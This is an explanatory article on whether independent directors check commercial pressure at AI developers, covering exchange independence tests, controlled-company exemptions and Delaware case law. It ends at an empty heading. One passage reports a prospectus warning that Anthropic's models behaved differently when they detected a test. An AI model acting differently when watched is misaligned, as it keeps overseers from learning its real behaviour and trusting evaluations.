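# Independent directors at AI companies: what counts as independent, and whether it checks commercial pressure

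## What boards do and who presses on them at AI companies

An independent director is a board member who has met a stated test for having no ties to the company, its managers or its owners. Stock exchanges, courts and charities each use a different test. Developers of advanced AI point to independent directors as a check on founders, investors and the pressure to earn revenue. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) lists them among the safeguards at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, but finds it "less clear" whether the safeguards work.

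A director who passes a written test is formally independent. That director may still lack independence in fact, which means being able and willing to decide against a founder, a chief executive or a large investor.

### What a board decides

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, often around ten people who meet several times a year, and the board hires a chief executive to run the business day to day. The board itself decides who the chief executive is and what they are paid, whether to merge or sell the company, when to issue new shares, and what the broad strategy should be. Managers make most other decisions, including which AI model to train next and when to release it, unless the board reserves those decisions for itself.

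A board's decisions about pay can shape a company for years. In January 2026, the month before the rocket and satellite company SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion restricted shares. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the shares vest in fifteen steps as the company's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. Vesting also requires a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

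The rest of a board's work is mostly oversight, much of it in committees. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) sets out a typical division of labour at Google's parent company. An audit committee oversees finances and infrastructure, and a risk and compliance committee, formed in October 2025, oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. A third committee handles pay and workplace matters, and a fourth handles succession and governance. At SpaceX, the board oversees risk while managers are directly responsible for assessing it and building the controls, so directors learn about a dangerous model mainly from the people they oversee.

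Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legally enforceable obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. US courts seldom second-guess a business decision when the directors were well informed and disinterested, meaning they had no personal stake in that decision.

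### Whom the directors serve

What the duty of loyalty requires depends on the company's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe it to the shareholders as investors. Delaware's Court of Chancery, the leading US court for company disputes, restated this in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes the court as holding that directors of such companies must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization." Directors may still spend money on safety or delay a product if they believe shareholders will be better off in the end. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are all ordinary corporations, but SpaceX is incorporated under Texas law, so the Delaware ruling does not bind it.

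A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is one, and its purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

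The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of the three interests. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the form as one that "allows" a board to pursue profit and mission together, which is a fair description of the discretion directors have. Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and the result was not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by an AI system cannot sue on that basis. A director is therefore fairly safe in court whether they put the mission or revenue first.

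At OpenAI, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty.

The settlement that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 went further than having directors balance stockholders' interests against others. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying that on safety and security questions, Group directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders." Jennings also said the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint and remove Group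 directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, reads the terms as giving the nonprofit sole power to appoint directors but not sole power to remove them. On that reading, someone else could remove a Group director whom the nonprofit wanted to keep, although the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

### Executive, investor and independent directors

Executive directors also manage the company. Examples include Musk and president Gwynne Shotwell at SpaceX, Sundar Pichai at Alphabet, and Sam Altman at OpenAI. They know the business best, and much of what the board reviews is their own work.

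An investor director is someone chosen or employed by an investor in the company. Because the investor's money is at risk, the director has good reason to question a wasteful chief executive, but also a reason to favour growth.

Calling a director independent means little without saying which test the director passed. An investor can also be an independent director. SpaceX's board found that five of its eight directors at listing were independent under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and four of those five had helped to found venture capital firms. Reuters' *Factbox-IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* traced the board's ties to Tesla, Google, PayPal and venture firms that had financed several of Musk's companies over two decades. Days after the listing, SpaceX added Roelof Botha as another independent director. Botha was PayPal's chief financial officer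 when Musk ran it and has long been an investor at Sequoia Capital, which has backed SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026).

### Who elects the boards

Several of these boards changed during 2026. OpenAI earlier listed eight Foundation directors, seven of whom also sat on the Group's board. In July the OpenAI Foundation added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its own board only, and he is a non-voting observer at the Group. With these appointments, the Foundation has eleven directors and the Group has nine.

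SpaceX had eight directors when it went public, and Roelof Botha became the ninth (Gibson, *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*, 2026). Donald Harrison, a Google executive, then gave notice on November 4 that he was leaving the board (Nieuws.nl, *SpaceX-bestuurslid vertrekt na Amerikaanse midterms*, 2026), which leaves eight.

| Company | Seats | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation 11, Group 9 (September 2026) | The Foundation's board fills its own seats; the Foundation appoints the whole Group board |
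| Anthropic | 7 (November 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects 4; shareholders elect 3, and the founders control that vote |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | 8 (November 2026) | Holders of Class B shares elect 51% of the board, rounded up; Class A and Class B holders together elect the rest |
| Alphabet | 10 (June 2026) | Class A and Class B shareholders together, every year |
| Meta | 15 (April 2025) | Class A and Class B shareholders together, every year |

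The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, appoints members of Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined. The founders control the other three seats through a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

At the other three companies, founders control board elections. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Alphabet. At SpaceX, Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing, and he also owns most of the Class B shares. CII (2026), a council of institutional investors, objected in a letter to SpaceX that this gives him control over the election of the entire board.

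SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies under Nasdaq's rules, meaning listed companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Controlled companies can skip some requirements, including the one for a majority of independent directors.

### Where the commercial pressure comes from

Commercial pressure reaches a board through the company's bills, its share price, its staff and its rivals.

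Compute is the largest expense for AI developers, who sign contracts for chips and data centres years ahead and must pay whether or not a model ships on time. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, according to Axios, as cited by the Longterm Wiki. A month later Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A board that holds back a model for safety reasons delays the income meant to pay for such contracts.

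AI companies depend on investors for money until they earn enough revenue to fund themselves. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its first public offering at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion, nearly all of it new money for the company (Anthropic, 2026). Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. From the next day, the share price could reflect the market's view of each board decision. Gadinis sets out the case that directors elected by a trust could tolerate a falling share price. It is plausible that their seats would be safe, but a low price would still make the next round of fundraising more expensive, and the directors would have to deal with that. OpenAI may soon face the same market pressure. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the July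 appointments to a possible listing in 2027.

Employees at these companies receive much of their pay in shares. In June 2026 Alphabet asked its shareholders to add 200 million shares to its stock plan. Share-based pay gives employees a personal interest in decisions that affect the company's value, and researchers with offers from competitors can leave over those decisions.

Competition pushes AI companies to release models quickly, because waiting loses them business. By June 2026 SpaceX had released four generations of its Grok model and was developing a fifth, and it advertised its speed to investors by comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a letter that Gadinis quotes, Anthropic's founders told investors that by withholding their most capable model until safeguards were ready they were "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." The letter also promotes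 the company to customers who value caution, so it is weak evidence of how much business the delay lost. It does show that a developer can accept some loss of this kind.

None of these pressures depends on a director's personal financial interest. Even a director who owns no shares and has never worked for the company sits on a board that must pay for compute and keep its researchers.

### The argument for independent directors

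The case for relying on independent directors comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Directors without ties to the company judge its decisions impartially.
2. They learn what they need to know.
3. They have the power to act on their judgment.
4. They can survive using that power.
5. Therefore the independence of directors checks commercial pressure.

Tests of independence bear mainly on the first premise, and even an impartial director may do little to check commercial pressure. An impartial director of an ordinary corporation asks what is best for the shareholders. That is a real check on a founder who wants to profit at the company's expense. It is a much weaker check on a release that would be lucrative for the company and dangerous for everyone else, because the director's duty and the commercial pressure then both favor the release. A director of a public benefit corporation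 may give the danger more weight than the profit, and a director of OpenAI Group must disregard the shareholders' financial interests when deciding a safety question.

The second premise depends on managers, who may not know enough themselves. Gadinis notes three warnings in Anthropic's prospectus: its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and the company may have less insight into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Directors with no ties to the company have, if anything, fewer informal ways to learn about such problems.

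A board's power depends partly on which decisions reach it. Its general authority over the company has little effect on a risky release if no rule requires managers to bring that release to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such a decision.

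The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 tested the fourth premise. Employees revolted, and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

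## The stock-exchange definition: no material ties to the company

The most widely used tests of a director's independence come from stock exchanges. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Both exchanges wrote their current definitions after boards failed to stop managers' accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, so the definitions are mainly about independence from management. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 matters more for AI developers because Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta all trade on Nasdaq. The NYSE's version, Section 303A.02, is similar but treats business payments quite differently.

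### The board's own finding

Both exchanges leave the main judgment to the company's board. Nasdaq's rule excludes executives, employees and anyone with a relationship that the board believes would interfere with their independent judgment as a director. Under the NYSE's rule, a director is independent only if the board finds that they have no "material relationship" with the company, directly or as a partner, shareholder or officer of another organisation. The NYSE gives commercial, banking, consulting, legal, charitable and family ties as examples. It also advises boards to consider how much a tie matters to the director's organisation as well as to the director.

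The director's own colleagues on the board, usually including the chief executive, make this finding, and no outside body approves it in advance. The company must name the directors it considers independent and describe the types of transaction the board weighed, so shareholders can often learn that a tie exists but not how large it is. The finding also matters under Delaware law, which since 2025 has presumed that a listed company's director who passes the exchange's test is impartial about most deals.

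### The fixed bars

Some ties rule a director out whatever the board thinks of them.

| Tie | Nasdaq | NYSE |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The director worked for the company in the past three years | Same |
| Family | A family member was an executive officer of the company in the past three years | Same |
| Pay | The director or a family member received over $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, not counting board fees | Same |
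| Auditor | The director or a family member is a partner in the company's outside auditor, or worked on its audit in the past three years | Similar, but a director with any current job at the auditor also fails |
| Interlocking pay committees | The director or a family member is an executive of another firm, and one of the company's executives sat on that firm's pay committee in the past three years | Similar, but an executive job that ended within the past three years also counts |
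| Business payments | The director or a family member is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of a firm that traded with the company, and payments in this fiscal year or any of the past three exceeded 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more | The director works for a firm that traded with the company, or a family member is an executive officer there, and payments in any of the past three fiscal years exceeded 2% of that firm's revenue or $1 million, whichever is more |

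The bar on interlocking pay committees prevents an exchange of favours. Suppose a director of an AI developer runs a software firm, and the developer's finance chief sits on the software firm's pay committee. The director would be overseeing someone who helps set the director's salary at the software firm.

Nasdaq's pay limit was $100,000 until August 2008, when the exchange raised it to match the figure in a federal disclosure rule, according to Cahill's *Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange Modify Rules for Director Independence* (2008). The limit did not come from any study of how much money sways a director. Board fees of any size don't count towards it, and neither does the salary of a relative who works for the company below executive rank. A director whose sibling earns millions of dollars a year as a researcher at the developer can therefore pass the pay test, although the board should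 still consider the relationship when making its general finding on independence.

Several other ties don't automatically disqualify a director. A former executive can qualify as independent three years after leaving. Work for a company's parent or subsidiary counts as work for the company if the two publish consolidated accounts, but work for a separate company with the same founder does not. Neither exchange automatically disqualifies a director for friendship, a shared history of investments, or owing their seat to a controlling founder.

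### Why owning shares is not a bar

A director can own a large block of the company's shares and still be independent under both tests. The NYSE says its concern is independence from management, so it does not treat owning "even a significant amount of stock" as disqualifying by itself. Nasdaq takes the same position in its commentary on Rule 5605.

Allowing large shareholdings suits the problem the exchanges set out to solve, since directors who own shares lose money when managers waste it. But it makes the test a poor guide to whether a director will resist commercial pressure. Suppose managers want to release a profitable model before its safety tests are complete. A director with $50 million in shares may be entirely independent of the managers and still stand to gain from the release. Under the exchanges' tests, that interest counts as a qualification or at worst as neutral. Because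 large shareholdings are allowed, founders of venture capital firms can also count as independent directors at SpaceX.

### How large a contract can pass

The two limits on business payments differ most when the company is very large. Suppose a director of an AI developer is also chief executive of a firm that buys AI services from it. The developer receives the money, so the limits on a year's purchases are:

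- Nasdaq: 5% of the developer's revenue, or $200,000 if that is more.
- NYSE: 2% of the revenue of the director's firm, or $1 million if that is more.

Suppose the developer's revenue is $50 billion a year. That is realistic for a leading developer, since Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both tests use revenue for a full fiscal year, not the annualised "run-rate" figures that companies like to announce, such as the $47 billion that Anthropic had passed by the time of MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*.

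| Yearly revenue of the director's firm | Most it can pay the developer under Nasdaq's limit | Most it can pay under the NYSE's limit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 billion | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $200 million |
| $200 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |

Nasdaq's limit is the looser one unless the director's firm has more than $125 billion in revenue, two and a half times the developer's. It has no effect on small and medium-sized customers. A firm with $1 billion in revenue could spend all of it on the developer's models, and its chief executive would still pass Nasdaq's test.

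Nasdaq measures payments against the recipient's revenue, which makes sense because the recipient is usually the party that depends on the relationship. A developer with $50 billion in revenue does not depend on one customer, but a customer can depend on the developer. If a firm has built its product on one developer's models, a price rise or a delayed release could ruin it. Its chief executive would then have a strong interest in the board's decisions, but as the developer's revenue grows, Nasdaq's limit lets the firm pay the developer more before its chief executive stops counting as independent. The NYSE measures payments against the revenue of the director's own firm, which better indicates how much the relationship matters to the director.

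When the developer pays the director's firm, both exchanges set the limit as a percentage of that firm's revenue. Suppose the director is an executive at a cloud company with $300 billion in revenue, and the developer rents computing power there. The developer could pay the cloud company up to $15 billion a year under Nasdaq's limit, or $6 billion under the NYSE's, without disqualifying the director. Large compute contracts are among the main sources of commercial pressure on AI developers, and a percentage limit allows larger contracts when the supplier has more revenue.

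Even if a contract is below the limit, the board must still find that the director has no material ties to the developer. The board could decide that a director whose firm spends $2 billion a year with the developer is not independent, but it would then be ruling against a colleague whose firm is a valuable customer.

The tests also differ in whose ties count. The NYSE's rule covers a director who is an employee of the other firm at any level, while Nasdaq's covers partners, controlling shareholders and executive officers. A mid-level employee of a large customer therefore passes Nasdaq's test but could fail the NYSE's. Someone who owns most of a supplier but doesn't work for it fails Nasdaq's test but isn't disqualified by the NYSE's fixed bar. Neither bar covers a director who has just left the other firm, however large the payments were while they ran it.

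### The stricter rule for audit committees

Members of the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and its outside auditor, must pass a second test. Both exchanges apply this test, which comes from Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

A member of this committee may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company apart from board fees. There is no $120,000 allowance. The ban also covers fees paid to the member's spouse, or to a law firm, consultancy or investment bank where the member is a partner or executive. It applies only while the member serves, though the exchanges' ordinary three-year look-backs still apply.

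Members also cannot be affiliates of the company, meaning people who control it or whom it controls. Someone who owns 10% or less of each class of voting shares and holds no executive post does not count as an affiliate. An investor with a larger stake can still qualify, but the board has to establish that the stake doesn't amount to control. Share ownership therefore matters more here than in the basic test, though very few directors of a trillion-dollar company would own enough for it to matter.

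Both exchanges require at least three members on the audit committee, all able to understand financial statements. Nasdaq also excludes anyone who helped prepare the company's statements in the past three years.

The ban on fees does not cover ordinary trade. The chief executive in the example, whose firm buys up to $2.5 billion of AI services a year, could therefore sit on the developer's audit committee under Nasdaq's rules.

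The committee's work is also not closely related to the decision to release a model. The NYSE requires it to help the board oversee the financial statements, the auditors, and compliance with the law. That would cover a release that might break an AI safety law, but it might not cover a dangerous release that no law forbids. Neither exchange requires a safety committee or sets a test for who can serve on one.

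### The exemption for controlled companies

Controlled companies, where one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, can skip much of this. According to the NYSE, they do not need:

- a majority of independent directors
- a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors
- a pay committee made up entirely of independent directors

Nasdaq waives equivalent requirements. Both exchanges keep the audit-committee rule and the requirement that independent directors meet regularly without managers. A company that uses the exemption must disclose it. If it later stops being a controlled company, it has a year to make its board comply.

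The usual argument for the exemption is that a majority owner can already protect their own investment and should be able to choose the board. That does little for smaller shareholders, who have the most to fear from a controlling owner and cannot outvote one, and the argument does not cover public safety.

Nasdaq counts two people who together hold most of a company's votes as a group only if they have filed a public notice that they are acting together. Larry Page and Sergey Brin's combined majority therefore does not by itself make Alphabet a controlled company. Meta is a controlled company because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes on his own.

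### How the tests apply to Anthropic

Anthropic declared itself a controlled company on the cover of its October 2026 prospectus. It qualifies because of the votes held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by the Utah news site KSL. Anthropic set up the Trust as an independent check on the company, but the Trust's votes also exempt Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's requirements for independent directors. The usual defence of this exemption doesn't fit this case well, since the Trust has no investment to protect.

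Anthropic has used the exemption for its nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, KSL reported. As an employee, she cannot be independent under Nasdaq's test. Newly listed companies get a year to make their committees fully independent, so without the exemption she could have stayed only until November 2027. After that, Anthropic would have had to replace her or let its independent directors choose the nominees.

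A nominating committee looks for new directors and recommends them to the board or the shareholders. Nasdaq doesn't require independent directors to approve a nominee if someone else has the legal right to choose that nominee, so the committee probably matters most for the three seats where the founders control the vote.

In early October, the board had six members and one vacancy, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Two of the six, Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, fail the fixed bars because they are employees. The other four were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors holding preferred shares had elected. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, a title that depends on the board having found him independent.

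Nasdaq's test does not disqualify any of those four simply because of who elected them, so an investor director can pass as easily as one the Trust chose. If all four pass, independent directors already make up a majority of the board, and Anthropic does not need that part of the exemption. At least three directors must pass in any case, because the audit committee must have three independent members within a year of listing.

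Liddell, a former White House official, and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, also make up Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Both are outsiders, though the company could have put its own executives on the committee without breaking any Nasdaq rule.

### Private companies

These rules don't apply to private companies. Until its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Anthropic could call any director independent by whatever standard it chose. It completed the offering the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

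OpenAI is still private, so when it calls a director independent, it is not using Nasdaq's or the NYSE's test, and no exchange can object. If the company went public with its present structure, it would probably qualify as a controlled company too, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. It would then need an independent audit committee, but not a majority of independent directors.

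### The United Kingdom and Hong Kong

The UK Corporate Governance Code comes closer than the US exchanges' rules to treating a financial stake as a problem. Like those rules, it lets the board decide who is independent, but it lists more circumstances that are likely to impair independence. These include representing a significant shareholder, holding the company's share options, and having served on the board for more than nine years. The list also includes employment by the company within the last five years and a material business relationship with it within the last three. An investor director who passes Nasdaq's test would often fail the UK one.

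The Code calls for at least half of a British board, not counting the chair, to be independent. Companies may depart from it if they explain why, so a board can still call a director independent who fails several of its tests for independence. The Code has little direct effect on leading AI developers. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is listed in New York.

Hong Kong's listing rules cover several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed there in January 2026. A listed company must have at least three independent non-executive directors, making up at least a third of the board. That is a smaller share than in New York or London, but companies cannot explain why they fall short instead of complying.

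When judging a director's independence, the Hong Kong exchange considers whether the director holds more than 1% of the company's shares, has material business dealings with it, depends on it financially, or sits on the board to protect a particular party's interests. The shareholding test is stricter than anything in Nasdaq's basic definition, though a 1% stake would be worth $15 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's offering. Hong Kong is also phasing in a nine-year limit on service, which will apply in full from 2031.

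Hong Kong differs most sharply from the United States in how it treats founders whose shares carry extra votes. In the United States, a founder with enough of those votes can exempt the company from having a majority of independent directors. In Hong Kong, each share carries one vote when shareholders appoint or remove an independent director, so founders who own only a small part of the company cannot use their extra votes to decide who oversees them.

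## The court definition: able to judge this decision impartially

Delaware's courts ask whether a director could judge a particular decision on its merits, given who stood to gain from it, rather than whether the director is independent in general. The same director may be able to judge a data-centre lease but not the chief executive's pay. Judges also look beyond the payments and jobs on an exchange's list, and have given weight to working at the same university, feeling gratitude and owning an aeroplane together. Anthropic, OpenAI Group and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, so their directors would face this test if a shareholder sued.

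### Interest and independence

To pass the courts' test, a director must be disinterested in the transaction and also independent, meaning not "beholden" to someone with an interest in it, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. Suppose Ann, a director of an AI developer, owns a start-up that the developer wants to buy. She has an interest in the purchase. Her fellow director Ben gains nothing from it, so he is disinterested, but if he owes his career to Ann, he is not independent of her.

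The answer usually determines how closely a court reviews the decision. If most of the board passes both halves, the court applies its usual deference, known as the business judgment rule. If most of the board fails, the directors may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair in both price and process. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes a middle level, enhanced scrutiny, for recurring situations that put even honest directors under subtle pressure. In the usual example, the sale of a company, the court asks whether the directors acted reasonably.

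The test also determines who controls a lawsuit against directors. When directors harm their company, the claim belongs to the company, and the board decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can sue in the company's name (a derivative suit) only by showing that asking the board to sue would be futile. To do that, the shareholder must show that at least half the directors gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who gained from it or faces such liability. Courts usually rule on this from the complaint alone, before the shareholder can demand emails or question witnesses.

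### How the courts have judged personal ties

The broadest reading of the test comes from a 2003 case about the software company Oracle. Shareholders accused the chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other directors of selling shares shortly before disappointing results. Oracle asked two Stanford professors who had joined its board after the sales to investigate, and they recommended dropping the claims. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the investigators. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and was considering giving much more.

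The professors who investigated had tenure, so no donor could get them fired, and the stock exchanges' fixed disqualification rules do not cover ties of this kind. The judge, Leo Strine, still let the suit continue. He thought the law should not treat directors as if only money motivated them, and found that the professors had not proved they could impartially weigh an accusation of insider trading against a colleague and two benefactors. A finding that directors lack independence lets a case continue, but the shareholders still have to prove wrongdoing. In this case, they lost the next year for lack of evidence.

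In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court found that ordinary friendship was not enough to show that a director could not judge impartially. A shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company wanted the company to sue Stewart, who controlled about 94% of the votes, over the damage from her sale of shares in another company. The shareholder pointed to directors who moved in Stewart's social circle, including one whose friendship with her had featured in a magazine. The court required facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their reputation than the relationship. It also found that Stewart's power over board elections was not enough by itself, which favours the directors of any company whose founder controls the vote.

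The justices attributed the difference from Oracle partly to the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence, whereas a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf without first asking the board to do so must overcome a presumption that the directors are impartial.

In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the court doubted that three directors of the games company Zynga could be impartial about suing Mark Pincus, its founder and controller. Pincus and other insiders had sold about $236 million of shares before the price collapsed. One director and her husband owned a private plane together with Pincus. Sharing a plane takes close cooperation, and the court inferred "detailed planning indicative of a continuing, close personal friendship," as quoted by the law firm Morris James. The other two directors were partners at a venture capital firm with a large stake in Zynga. Zynga's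 board had not classed them as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court thought that directors who failed the exchange's test were unlikely to be impartial about such a lawsuit.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether gratitude to a chief executive's family could keep a director from deciding impartially whether to sue that executive. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder wanted to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and the board. One director had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and risen to chief financial officer, and the Kruse family had led a campaign to name a college building after him. The lower court found him independent because he had once voted against Kruse on a governance question. The Supreme Court disagreed, because opposing someone on a vote is much easier than suing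 them. This left too few independent directors for the board to decide impartially whether to sue, so the shareholder's case went ahead.

*Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) came after a full trial, so the judge, Kathaleen McCormick, could examine how directors had behaved. In 2018, Tesla's board had granted Elon Musk share options that could be worth about $56 billion. Musk had about 22% of the votes, but McCormick found that he controlled this transaction through his standing at Tesla and his ties to the directors negotiating with him. Antonio Gracias was an old friend who took holidays with Musk's family and had invested in several of his companies. Robyn Denholm, who later became chair, had earned most of her wealth from serving on Tesla's board. McCormick found no real bargaining over the size of the grant. Shareholders had approved it, but Tesla had told them the directors were independent and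 had not disclosed these ties, and McCormick cancelled the whole grant.

Tesla's shareholders approved the pay a second time, but McCormick held that the company had misled them again and that the new vote did not cure the problem, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation*. In December 2025 the Supreme Court gave Musk the options back and awarded the plaintiff $1. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (2025) notes that the justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty, so they ruled only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. McCormick's findings about the directors still stand, but the higher court did not endorse them.

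### The 2025 amendment

By then Delaware's legislature had changed the law by passing SB 21 in March 2025. The bill rewrote section 144 of the state's corporation statute, which covers deals in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have an interest. Under the new version, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, courts presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party, if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's criteria for independence. Where a controlling shareholder is involved, the board must apply those criteria as if that shareholder were the company.

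A shareholder can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. A material relationship can be familial, financial, professional or of any other kind that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, so a very close friendship could count. Nomination or election by an interested person is not, on its own, evidence against a director.

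In *Sandys*, failing Nasdaq's test counted against two directors. Passing an exchange's test now counts heavily in a director's favour, although the exchanges wrote those tests to address managers' influence.

SB 21 also narrowed who counts as a controlling shareholder. A person without majority power over board elections now counts only if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's control, so Musk's 22% of Tesla would fall short. When a controlling shareholder makes a deal with the company, approval by either an impartial committee or the other shareholders in a vote can now protect the deal. Courts required both before the amendment, as Open Casebook explains. Deals that take a company private still need both, unless the controller can prove they are fair.

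The first ruling on the presumption, *Ayers v. Foley*, came in June 2026. It concerned a $50 million share grant by the insurer Fidelity National Financial to its founder and chair. The judge, Lori Will, applied the presumption when deciding whether the shareholder first had to ask the board to sue, a question the statute does not mention. According to Bouchard, Darby and Lu, in *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, she held that the quality of the allegations matters and that "a collection of trivial facts" does not become substantial because there are many of them. Shared service on other boards, joint minority investments in sports teams and other business connections with the founder were not enough to overcome the presumption.

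The complaint about the directors' own pay survived. Directors who set their own pay are interested, and no impartial shareholders had approved it, so the defendants must show that the pay was fair. The amendment therefore protects a director who profits personally less than one who has a social or indirect tie to the person profiting. Social and indirect ties are common on technology boards, where the same investors and executives work together at one company after another.

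In another Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, a case failed against most of a board even though the section 144 protections were unavailable. The court found it conceivable that directors had been grossly negligent in approving a merger and that shareholders had voted on misleading information. It still dismissed the claims against every director except a conflicted chief executive and one who had secretly negotiated a consulting deal. The others were disinterested, no one alleged that they had acted in bad faith, and the company's charter protected them from paying damages for carelessness.

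### The challenge to SB 21

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged the amendment in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets in a deal with its controlling shareholder. He argued that SB 21 stripped the Court of Chancery of its constitutional power to do equity (to grant fair remedies such as injunctions), and that applying it to past deals took away claims shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims and that the legislature had changed only the standards for granting relief. They also held that no one had lost a vested right.

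*Rutledge* settled whether the legislature could pass SB 21. Whether an exchange's test is a good guide to impartiality was not before the justices.

Supporters of the amendment wanted predictability, because under the older cases a board had to guess whether a judge would treat a friendship like Martha Stewart's or like the one with the plane. Dechert, a law firm, mentions reports that large public companies were considering leaving Delaware, and Tesla had moved to Texas in 2024. Potter Anderson, which defended the law for the state, adds that officials wanted to protect the fees that companies pay to incorporate in Delaware. The wish to protect fees explains why the state acted, but it has no bearing on whether the presumption is accurate.

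Critics say that the amendment moves power from shareholders to boards and controllers. One of them, Faruqi & Faruqi, has an obvious interest because it sues on shareholders' behalf, but Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* also predicts more early dismissals. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026), courts have long told shareholders to investigate before suing, and the deal may close before they finish. The protections rule out most damages, and an injunction to stop a deal in time can require an expensive bond.

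The critics' argument is strongest on personal ties. McCormick could weigh the Tesla directors' friendships because the case reached trial, where she had testimony and internal documents. A shareholder must now plead equally strong facts at the start of a case, largely from public records, which rarely contain much about friendships.

### Disinterest at a public benefit corporation

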